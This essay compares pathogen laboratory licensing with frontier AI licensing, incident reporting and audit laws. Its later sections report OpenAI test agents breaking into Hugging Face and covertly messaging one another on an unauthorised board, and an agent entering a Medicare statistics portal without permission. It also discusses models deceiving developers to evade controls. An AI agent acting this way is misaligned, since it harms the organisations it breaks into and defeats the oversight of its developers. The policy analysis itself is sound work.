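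Economist Impact describes the Index as an assessment of existing capacity, "not as a predictive measure", and attributes real outcomes partly to political decisions and chance. That is a fair defence of the Index as a checklist, but it weakens the case for paying attention to the ranking, since governments would have little reason to build capacity that made no difference to outcomes.

Early studies compared the scores with reported COVID-19 deaths and found no useful relationship, or found that countries with high scores had done worse. The main reply was that reported deaths are a poor test, because countries with good laboratories and records detect more of their deaths, and rich countries have older populations, which the disease hit hardest. A later study in BMJ Global Health found that the pandemic was less deadly in countries that rank high on the Index, according to NTI's staff page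 *Nathan A. Paxton, PhD*. NTI co-produces the Index, so it has an interest in that result, but the criticism of reported deaths is still sound. High-ranking countries also tend to be richer, so even a careful correlation may partly reflect better hospitals.

The argument over COVID-19 has little bearing on biosafety, which is one of the GHS Index's 37 indicators. Nobody appears to have tested the biosafety scores directly by comparing them with laboratory accidents. A crude comparison would make good scores look harmful, because the United States has a perfect biosafety score but also keeps unusually full records and accounts for most of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues counted.

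### What eight infections can prove

A government could count infections before and after a reform instead of using scorecards, but infections are so rare that chance can hide even a large improvement.

Suppose a country has eight laboratory infections in eight years, and a reform then halves the true rate. The country should expect four infections in the next eight years, but four might also occur without any reform. If infections happen independently and the expected number stays at eight, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events, gives the chance of exactly *k* infections as e⁻⁸ × 8ᵏ / *k*!. Adding the results for zero to four infections gives 0.0996, so four or fewer would occur about 10% of the time with no improvement.

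Even this is too generous, because it treats eight as the country's true rate, when the first eight infections were partly luck too. If nothing changed, each of the twelve infections across the two periods was equally likely to fall in either one, and the chance of four or fewer falling in the second period is 19%.

An effective reform can also look like a failure. Researchers usually treat a result as convincing if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, which here would take three or fewer infections. A reform that halved the rate would achieve this only 43% of the time, so an honest evaluation would more often than not fail to confirm that the reform had worked.

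The Public Health Agency of Canada's annual counts for 2016 to 2023 add up to 13 confirmed infections, not eight, plus 17 suspected ones.

| Infections before | Infections after a halving | Chance of so few without a reform, if the old rate is known | Chance if the old rate is only estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (illustration) | 4 | 10% | 19% |
| 13 (Canada, confirmed) | 6 | 3% | 8% |
| 30 (Canada, confirmed and suspected) | 15 | 0.2% | 2% |

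Including suspected cases increases the test's calculated statistical power, but the same reform may change how readily doctors suspect a laboratory infection. Using confirmed infections alone, and treating the old rate as known, Canada would need about twelve years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the infection rate, and it would probably change its rules again in that time.

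These calculations also assume that one infection does not lead to another, which is false in an outbreak. The SARS infections in Beijing had a common source, and a single outbreak can double a country's total, so real counts vary more than the formula predicts.

The problem is worse for events that have not happened. The Federal Select Agent Program has a record of about 21 years without a member of the public falling ill because of a registered laboratory. If the true rate were one such illness every twenty years, the chance of a record that clean would still be about 35%. The chance would fall below 5% only if the rate were above roughly one every seven years. For escapes that could start a pandemic, even one a century would be far too many, and no national record could rule out that rate.

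### Measures that carry information

To know whether it is improving, a regulator needs to consistently count something that happens more often than infection. The obvious candidates are inspection findings, reporting delays, near misses and repeat violations, but laboratories or officials can distort all of them.

**Inspection findings** are numerous enough to track over time. In 2017–18 Canadian inspectors recorded about six departures from the biosafety standard for each licence they inspected. A fall of a quarter would probably stand out from ordinary variation, even though faults tend to cluster in badly run laboratories. But the figure means little if the regulator picks the laboratories that concern it most, or if its inspectors become stricter. Inspecting some laboratories at random would solve the first problem, as it did for the researchers in California. Occasionally sending two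 inspectors separately to the same laboratory would show how much the findings depend on the inspector.

Inspection findings also need to be weighted by severity, as the CDC visit to Texas A&M showed. A long list of minor faults may mean only that the inspectors were checking paperwork.

Reporting delay is harder to dismiss as a measure, because every report provides a data point and the dates are easy to check. Canada's published median leaves out unreported accidents and is published too early to include the slowest reports. A regulator could address the second problem by waiting two years to publish the final figure, and by giving the share of reports that took more than a month as well as the median.

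**Near misses** are events that could have caused an infection but did not. Canada recorded 436 exposure incidents from 2016 to 2023, more than thirty for every confirmed infection, so chance affects this count much less than the count of infections. Reporting habits affect it more, and the annual count has varied far more than chance alone would produce. The count is therefore most useful alongside the number of infections, and the regulator should worry if both rise over several years.

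One can also estimate how many accidents a regulator misses by looking for them in other sources. GAO did this for failed attempts to kill pathogens and more than doubled the number of cases known to the American program. A regulator could do the same each year with a sample of laboratories' occupational health records, checking what share of the recorded exposures had been reported to it. This figure would be more informative than the accident count because a rise in it would be unambiguously good news.

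**Repeat violations** show whether a correction lasted. Canada's headline indicator can stay high even if the same laboratory makes the same mistake at every inspection. The share of faults that reappear at the next inspection would reveal this. This measure works best for high-containment laboratories, which inspectors visit every few years. Inspections of Canadian risk group 2 laboratories are so infrequent that both the staff and the equipment may have changed by the next one.

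These measures are suitable for tracking one country over time. Comparing countries would require the same people to inspect randomly chosen laboratories in each, using the same checklist. King's College London recommends that states take part in peer reviews of one another's high-risk laboratories, and those reviews could provide the inspectors. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into laboratories the governments had not chosen, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree.

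## Would a pathogen-style licence work for frontier AI developers?

People who want to license AI developers have taken pathogen licensing as a precedent, although nobody can show how many infections it has prevented. They propose that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should need government permission before training or releasing such a model. Canada already requires laboratories to get government permission before holding pathogens.

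The main proposal for licensing frontier AI developers comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023), which describes two licences. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that the model met safety standards, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves could steal a model before release and because companies use new models internally long before the public sees them. It could require strong security, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

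Laws seldom require permission at the research stage. Anderljung and colleagues cite two American exceptions, experimental aircraft and FSAP. They thought licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and possibly excessive for the models of 2023. They also wanted better standards and tests first. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the objection that they are too weak to license is less convincing now, but the point about tests still matters.

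The idea has since reached Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### What the select agent study found

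Anderson-Samways and Acharya looked for lessons for AI in FSAP's record. They read official documents and published research, and interviewed three former CDC officials, all microbiologists who had worked on the program's inspections. Two of them also checked the draft. One of the three had moved to a senior post at a laboratory that FSAP inspects, so the interviews included a little of the regulated side's perspective.

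The first claim is that a licence can cover research as well as finished products. The best evidence comes from experiments that need separate approval. Between 2014 and 2021, CDC received 113 requests about experiments that might need it. Twenty did, and CDC refused eight because they could have made a disease harder to control. These refusals are better evidence than the number of suspended registrations because they came before the work began. But the requests came from only nine of the 276 registered organisations, and CDC could refuse only experiments that scientists reported to it.

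The study also claims that government inspectors can know enough to oversee a technical field. GAO had found that most laboratory staff it interviewed thought inspectors did, and that most inspectors held advanced degrees in relevant subjects. But the former officials described inspectors who came straight from university with five days of training, and who lost touch with research after joining CDC. Anderson-Samways and Acharya expected hiring to be even harder for an AI regulator, because the industry pays much more.

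All three officials agreed that FSAP's list handles engineered pathogens poorly, and the study favours Canada's approach, which combines a list with risk assessment. It also acknowledges that some of its lessons for AI rest on arguments AI specialists had already made, and that FSAP only illustrates them. The study is reasonable evidence that governments can license hazardous research, but it could not test whether the same methods suit AI.

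### One developer and six Canadian steps

Suppose a New York company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans to train its largest model yet. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text the State Senate publishes has rough equivalents for most of the steps a Canadian laboratory goes through.

A Canadian laboratory first grades its organism's risk using a published method, and the regulator checks the result. Under a similar licence, an AI company would have to grade a model before building it, and there is no common scale for doing so. Under the RAISE Act, the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses the model against them and publishes a summary by release day. No official has to confirm the assessment.

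Grading a model's risk before training also requires predicting how dangerous it will be. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, a National Research Council committee considered in 2010 whether FSAP could replace its list with predictions from genetic sequences. It concluded that predictions of traits such as virulence would not be reliable enough for regulators to use for decades. AI regulators could partly avoid this problem by licensing in stages. Developers commonly save copies of a model during training, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing them. A regulator could approve training up to the point where one of these copies is saved and require new approval if the model proved more dangerous than expected, much as Canada requires a new licence when an organism moves up a risk group.

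Canada's next requirement is a Plan for Administrative Oversight. New York's counterpart is a frontier AI framework, in which the developer explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. New York is stricter in one respect. The company must publish its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for later ones. But nobody has to approve the framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising little. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help officials review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but the Act does not require a company to act on a bad review.

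The RAISE Act's nearest equivalent to the biological safety officer is three named contacts who answer officials' inquiries. They do much less than the Canadian officer, and FSAP's equivalent officer also runs a drill at least once a year. An AI safety officer would need access to test results and protection from dismissal for telling the regulator something unwelcome. CDC prefers officers who do active research at the laboratory, who know the work but also have a stake in its continuing.

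The RAISE Act has no equivalent of security clearance. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, but the state does not vet anyone. A clearance scheme would presumably cover everybody who can copy the weights, which might include engineers working from abroad and staff of the cloud company that owns the computers. It could also slow hiring, as late clearances can in Canada.

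Canada inspects a site before licensing work there with the most dangerous organisms, whereas New York does not require a visit before an AI developer registers or starts training. An inspector could check, for example, who has access to the model's weights and whether the company ran the tests it described. To check the test results, the inspector would also need access to the model and enough computing power to run it.

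Finally, a Canadian licence holder must notify the minister before making a change that could affect containment. The New York company must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, and its own framework defines what counts as substantial. Officials could therefore learn of a model on the day the public does. They may hear earlier if the company uses the model internally, because it must send them a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The company does not have to tell officials before it trains a model, and none of the New York steps requires an official to approve its plans.

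### Copies, changes and contested tests

Model weights would be harder for a regulator to track than vials of a pathogen, because nobody can count the copies of a file. FSAP can order a laboratory to stop work and secure its stocks. An AI regulator could give a developer a similar order about its own servers, but it could not retrieve a copy that had already left them. A stolen pathogen can also be multiplied, but growing it takes skill and equipment, while somebody with stolen weights could run the model on rented computers.

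Training the largest AI models is easier to police than pathogen research because it requires enormous data centres that few companies can afford, whereas someone can culture bacteria in a small room. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies than Canada's thousand or so pathogen licensees and could get to know each of them well, as Canadian officials can with their handful of risk group 4 laboratories. But each company would be far richer than a university laboratory and better able to fight a refusal in court.

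A model's abilities can change after its first training, when developers train it further or connect it to other software, whereas anthrax bacteria have much the same properties in any laboratory. A licence that described the model could therefore soon be out of date. A model that could deceive its developer could also mislead a test, a problem that inspectors of bacteria do not face. The RAISE Act's definition of critical safety incidents includes a model using deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls.

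The comparison is weakest on testing. A pathogen's risk group is based on a record of who fell ill and how badly. AI has no comparable record of catastrophic harm, so a model's grade depends almost entirely on tests. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities were at an early stage. They wanted tests that were more standardised, less reliant on the evaluator's judgement and better indicators of real danger.

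Developers can also train a model on a published test until it passes, and a published test for a dangerous ability could help someone build a model with that ability. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend keeping some tests secret and changing them often. They cite a study of about 2,250 violations found by FSAP inspectors, in which unannounced inspections uncovered more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. But outsiders cannot check a secret test, and a company might fairly complain that it did not know what it had to pass. Canada avoids that complaint by publishing the risk groups of known organisms.

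### Compute thresholds and company safety levels

The RAISE Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Like FSAP's list of agents, this threshold lets a company quickly tell whether the law applies. But officials list an agent because they know it is dangerous, while the amount of computation is only a rough sign of what a model can do. A biosafety law on the same principle would cover every culture tank above a certain size, so it would include harmless work and miss a dangerous organism in a small flask.

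A fixed threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to achieve more with less computation. The Sanders–Casar bill would let the head of the new department redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changes, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). That would keep the rule current but give one official great power over an industry. A better use of the threshold would be to decide which models get a closer look. The 2010 committee similarly proposed a "yellow flag" for worrying genetic sequences. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would flag models with unusual size, training data or methods.

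New York adds a revenue test that has no parallel in the pathogen laws. Canada, for example, does not excuse small companies from its anthrax rules. In New York, only developers whose group revenue exceeds $500 million must register and publish a framework. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train an equally large model and owe only a basic report at release and notice of serious incidents. Federal rules proposed by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would close most of this gap. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that they would also cover developers that build very large models and spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

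Some developers also grade the danger of their own models. Anthropic based its first scheme, in 2023, loosely on biosafety levels, but used a single level for both a model's danger and the safeguards it required. Laboratories treat a pathogen's risk group and its containment level separately, so an inspector can ask whether the containment suits the risk.

It matters more that the company wrote its own scale. An American university chooses the containment level for much of its work, but from a manual that government scientists publish and the university cannot edit. An AI developer can revise its own thresholds when a new model is about to cross one. From January, New York will require large developers to publish any material change to a framework within 30 days, with a justification. Outsiders will see when a company lowers its standards, but the Act gives them no way to stop it.

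### Objections to licensing

Licensing could protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies, and they suggest subsidies to help smaller ones comply. The select agent rules give some idea of the burden. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than a fifth of researchers working with listed agents said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. A later literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the rules had held back research.

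Any company that can pay for 10²⁶ calculations can afford the paperwork, but delay is a more serious problem. One of the three former officials said that a researcher at her laboratory expected to wait a year for registration, which is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months. The regulator could promise a decision within a set period, but an understaffed regulator might meet the deadline by approving applications it had not properly examined.

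The shortage of experts could also lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials who know less than the companies have to rely on what the companies tell them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest drawing on independent experts and making officials wait before they take jobs with the companies they regulated. The waiting period might make hiring even harder, because specialists could be reluctant to take a job that delayed their move to the best-paid alternative.

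New York requires large developers to share the cost of running the office that oversees them. This partly addresses the cost of good staff, because the state could pay its experts more without charging taxpayers more. The charge creates less of a conflict of interest than the fee a laboratory pays for an ISO audit, because a developer cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. Even so, the office may hesitate to antagonise the few companies that fund it.

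Officials may also fear approving the wrong model. One of the former officials thought CDC's leaders were wary of risk assessment partly because they could be liable if they judged a risk badly, whereas with a checklist they could say that the laboratory should have followed it. AI officials might respond by refusing too many models, or by replacing their judgement with a checklist.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case for licensing. Canada requires a licence from everyone who possesses a covered pathogen. The same rule for AI would require one from everyone who downloaded a covered model, which would effectively ban open release above the threshold but leave smaller models open. Some supporters of licensing would accept that. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, who wanted the government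 to be able to stop the free sharing of tools above a certain size and capability.

A national licence would do little to control open-weight models released abroad, because customs officers can stop a pathogen culture at the border but not a download. It would still control what a country's own developers release, so it would be more useful in the United States, which has many of the leading companies, than in a country that mostly uses models developed elsewhere.

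AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with transparency rules rather than permission, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Canada's pathogen licences partly address this problem by referring to a standard that the agency can revise without reissuing the licences. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, argues for requiring permission first, because insurance and compensation work only when somebody can pay for the damage afterwards, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe.

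I think there is good reason to license models that could cause a catastrophe, but the regulator would have to be able to identify them. Governments already know how to run the administrative parts of licensing, such as inspections and clearances, and could adapt them to AI. Pathogen regimes offer much less help with judging how dangerous something new is. Where nobody can say whether a risk is acceptable, Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest slowing or pausing development until methods for assessing risk improve. A regulator that followed this advice might refuse every application for the most capable models, and the licence would then work as a moratorium.

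### Permission, registration or disclosure?

The wording of these schemes can mislead. FSAP calls its system registration, but it is a licence because officials can refuse to register a laboratory. New York's law sounds like a licence but isn't one. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

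But the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the section gives officials no power to refuse it. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any others under the Act. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. Officials opened the online portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

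| Place | What the developer must do | Can officials refuse in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | File a statement and publish a framework | No |
| California, since January 2026 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents | No |
| European Union | Notify the European Commission when a model reaches, or will reach, 10²⁵ calculations, and manage its risks | No, though the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |
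| China | Pass a security assessment and register before opening certain services to the public | In effect yes for public release, but not for training |

The European and Chinese entries are based on the EU's AI Act of 2024 and China's interim measures on generative AI of 2023. China comes closest to requiring permission, because a service that could influence public opinion cannot in practice open to the public until the authorities have registered it. But the measures mostly govern the content a service may show users, and they do not apply to models kept for research or internal use. None of the four places appears to require permission before training, the stage that resembles possessing a pathogen.

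The US federal government has no licensing law for AI either. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In late November, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that the main proposals in Congress had not yet become law.

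The government nevertheless used export controls to halt access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Export law let officials intervene without first assessing the models, which a licensing authority would have done.

Several proposals would give the government more explicit power to stop models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models. Under Anthropic's narrower draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have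 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

Such bills differ from a licence mainly in who bears the burden of proof. A Canadian laboratory cannot start work until the minister is satisfied that it poses no undue risk. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release its model unless the government persuaded a judge that disaster was close. Because current tests are so uncertain, the side that bears the burden of proof will often lose.

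Two bills come closer to a licence. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, which is an easier condition than passing the tests. Fines would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further, giving officials complete access to a developer's premises and computers and setting prison terms of up to 20 years.

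*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would also ban artificial superintelligence outright. It defines this to include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. Canada's ban on smallpox is much simpler to apply, because a laboratory can identify the virus. Companies and officials could argue for years over whether a particular model met the bill's definition.

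When the bill appeared, the Republican majority in Congress made its passage unlikely. Democrats won control in the November elections. Wilkins reports that the bill is gaining support, but moderate Democrats have not committed to it. President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI and could veto the bill.

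## How should AI incidents be reported and AI developers inspected?

No American law requires a developer to get permission before training a model. Private investors pay for most of the work, so the government can rarely set conditions through grants. Officials learn about the most capable models mainly from developers' documents and reports, and from the tests developers let outsiders run. Pathogen regulators depend on the same sources, but most of them can also inspect laboratories in person.

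### Self-review and the White House accord

A developer's safety framework is a form of self-review, in which the company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. An American biosafety committee also works for the institution it reviews, but it applies guidelines that NIH wrote, and at least two of its members come from outside it.

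Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring its own framework, but is unlikely to break it by writing a weak one.

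On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is expected to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have both report to an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

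The accord adds an outside audit to the companies' self-review, but it has no published standard like ISO 35001 for pathogen labs and no accreditor to check the auditors. It leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. A company could comply fully even if it hired a lenient evaluator.

The board committee may be the most useful part. Pirbright's biological safety officer spent four years trying to get funding for new drains. A safety team at an AI developer that reports directly to the board might get a decision sooner, though the board also answers to investors who want the next model released.

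### Illinois requires audits and California registers auditors

Laws are only starting to require independent audits of AI developers. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July, as the first in the country to require annual outside audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the full reports will go to the state's emergency-management agency and attorney general, and the public will see redacted summaries. Outsiders usually learn less than this from an ISO 35001 certificate.

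The Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows the framework it wrote. As with laboratory certification, the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the state would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Each is probably right about part of the job, since an accountant can check whether a company ran the tests it promised but would struggle to judge whether they were the right tests.

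A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits, according to a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law left them out. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that focus on the auditors themselves, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains.

From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, which must show the state that it has expertise in AI risk. Neither law requires developers to be audited, but they have an incentive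 to be, because a court hearing a claim about harm from a model may take an audit into account.

These rules still let the developer choose its auditor. On 18 November, a panel that Newsom convened proposed that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations to them itself. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assignment by the state would remove much of that pressure if companies also had to give the assigned auditor access.

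### What must a developer report?

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, a gap Governor Newsom's office criticized in *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does require reporting, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines that developers can follow to show compliance.

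| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular count |
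| California | Death or injury after theft of model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Closely modelled on California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual summary |

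The events that trigger a report matter more than the deadlines, which journalists have concentrated on. In California a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the other triggers require that somebody was hurt. Canadian laboratories, by contrast, must report possible exposures even if nobody falls ill.

California's remaining reporting trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

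New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than it sounds because a company cannot postpone its report by prolonging the investigation. According to Infobae, the clock starts when the company determines that an incident happened or knows facts that make it reasonable to believe so. Canada's rule for laboratories works similarly.

California exempts individual incident reports from public-records requests, much as American law does for accidents with listed agents. Even legislators may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025). The annual report will omit names, but readers may still be able to identify the companies, because only a handful train models large enough to be covered. Reports from BSL-4 laboratories are hard to anonymize for the same reason. Regulators could still publish what went wrong and why, as Canada does for laboratory accidents.

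### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 37 days after that finding. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, published reports the same day, as Fortune noted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Readers could compare the company's account with two others, which they could not do for most of the laboratory accidents in the pathogen record. But METR and Redwood presumably needed OpenAI's consent to see the evidence,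 whereas ministers commissioned the reviews after Pirbright and decided what they should examine.

Whether California's law covered the breach is debatable. Nobody died, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. METR found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, so OpenAI might have had to report that the agents had used deception to subvert its controls. OpenAI could argue that the agents had deceived nobody, or that their behaviour did not raise the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't check whether it filed a report, because the law keeps reports confidential.

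Newsom's order of 18 September asked for advice on adding "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the legal definition, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. That suggests his officials doubted the existing wording was enough. The European code fits the attack better, since it names cyberattacks among the serious breaches that a developer should report within five days. But a company might argue that a model it never released in Europe falls outside the Act, and the Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August, after the attack.

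### Eighty-three days to reach Canberra

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent entered a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government presented to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

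| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff there read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
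| 19 September | Other ministers, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, but conceded that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. He accepted that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old training and testing records after the Hugging Face attack.

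The Medicare breach would probably not have required a report under California's or New York's rules, because nobody was hurt and the published accounts do not mention deception of OpenAI. If it had, and if OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the deadline would have been 15 August in New York, 17 August under the European code and 27 August in California, two weeks before the email.

But meeting those deadlines would not necessarily have helped Services Australia. California's law sends reports to a state office, which may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. It does not mention the victim or foreign governments. A useful duty would therefore require reports to both a regulator and the organisation whose system the agent entered, each at a monitored address.

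The tabled documents also show that victims can have reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. Other operators with the same weakness would have wanted to know at once, though some delay is reasonable while a portal is still open to attack. A regulator that has both sides' reports can set the publication date better than either side can. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting scheme, which OpenAI says it would support.

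### Who hosts the testers, who pays and who can publish?

The UK and US governments already have bodies whose staff test frontier models, but neither body is a regulator. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both test models that developers agree to share.

| Body | Host | Who pays | Who controls publication? | Can it stop work? |
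|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Technology department | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreements with developers | No |
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Taxpayers | The department, within similar agreements | No |
| New York's new evaluation centre | Binghamton University, a state university | $55 million in donations and capital | Not yet clear | No |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | A private firm | The developer | The developer publishes a redacted summary; the state gets the full report | No |
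| Evaluator embedded in a company | The developer | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Only if the company allows it |

Both government bodies are part of organisations with an interest in the industry. Britain's technology department tries to attract AI investment, and in 2025 it signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that included using AI in public services. Defra was in a similar position at Pirbright, where it was both customer and inspector. The AI institute's conflict is milder because it grants no licences. If the conflict does harm, it will most likely be by leading the institute to soften or delay a finding, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

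CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. One of its best-known evaluations of 2025 was critical of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The criticism may have been entirely fair, but a body whose parent department wants American companies to win will find it easier to publish bad news about their rivals. The department also administers export controls, which the government used in June 2026 to halt access to two Anthropic models. Officials could in principle act on CAISI's findings, but only through a law written for another purpose.

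Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. In his order, Newsom asked whether California should require such evaluators at every frontier developer.

The best precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permanent inspectors at power plants, who see routine work that a visitor would miss. They are government employees, and the plant's owner can't end the arrangement if it dislikes their reports. An evaluator who stays at the company's invitation has similar access to the work but much less freedom to criticise it. METR relies largely on donations, so the pressure its staff member described comes less from fees than from the need for continued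 access.

An embedded evaluator would be more independent if its contract let it publish without the company's approval, apart from agreed security details, and contact a regulator directly. Neither term would give it the power to stop work, so it would also need the backing of a public body, as a British safety committee has from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

### What the pathogen record supports

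A duty to report near misses is well supported, at least as a way of measuring safety. Canada records enough exposures to show a trend, but too few confirmed infections to do so. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to report whenever an agent enters a system without permission, whether or not it does damage. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, so such events are already common enough to count. Reporting might also make later breaches rarer, but this is conjecture, since no pathogen regulator has shown that reporting reduces accidents.

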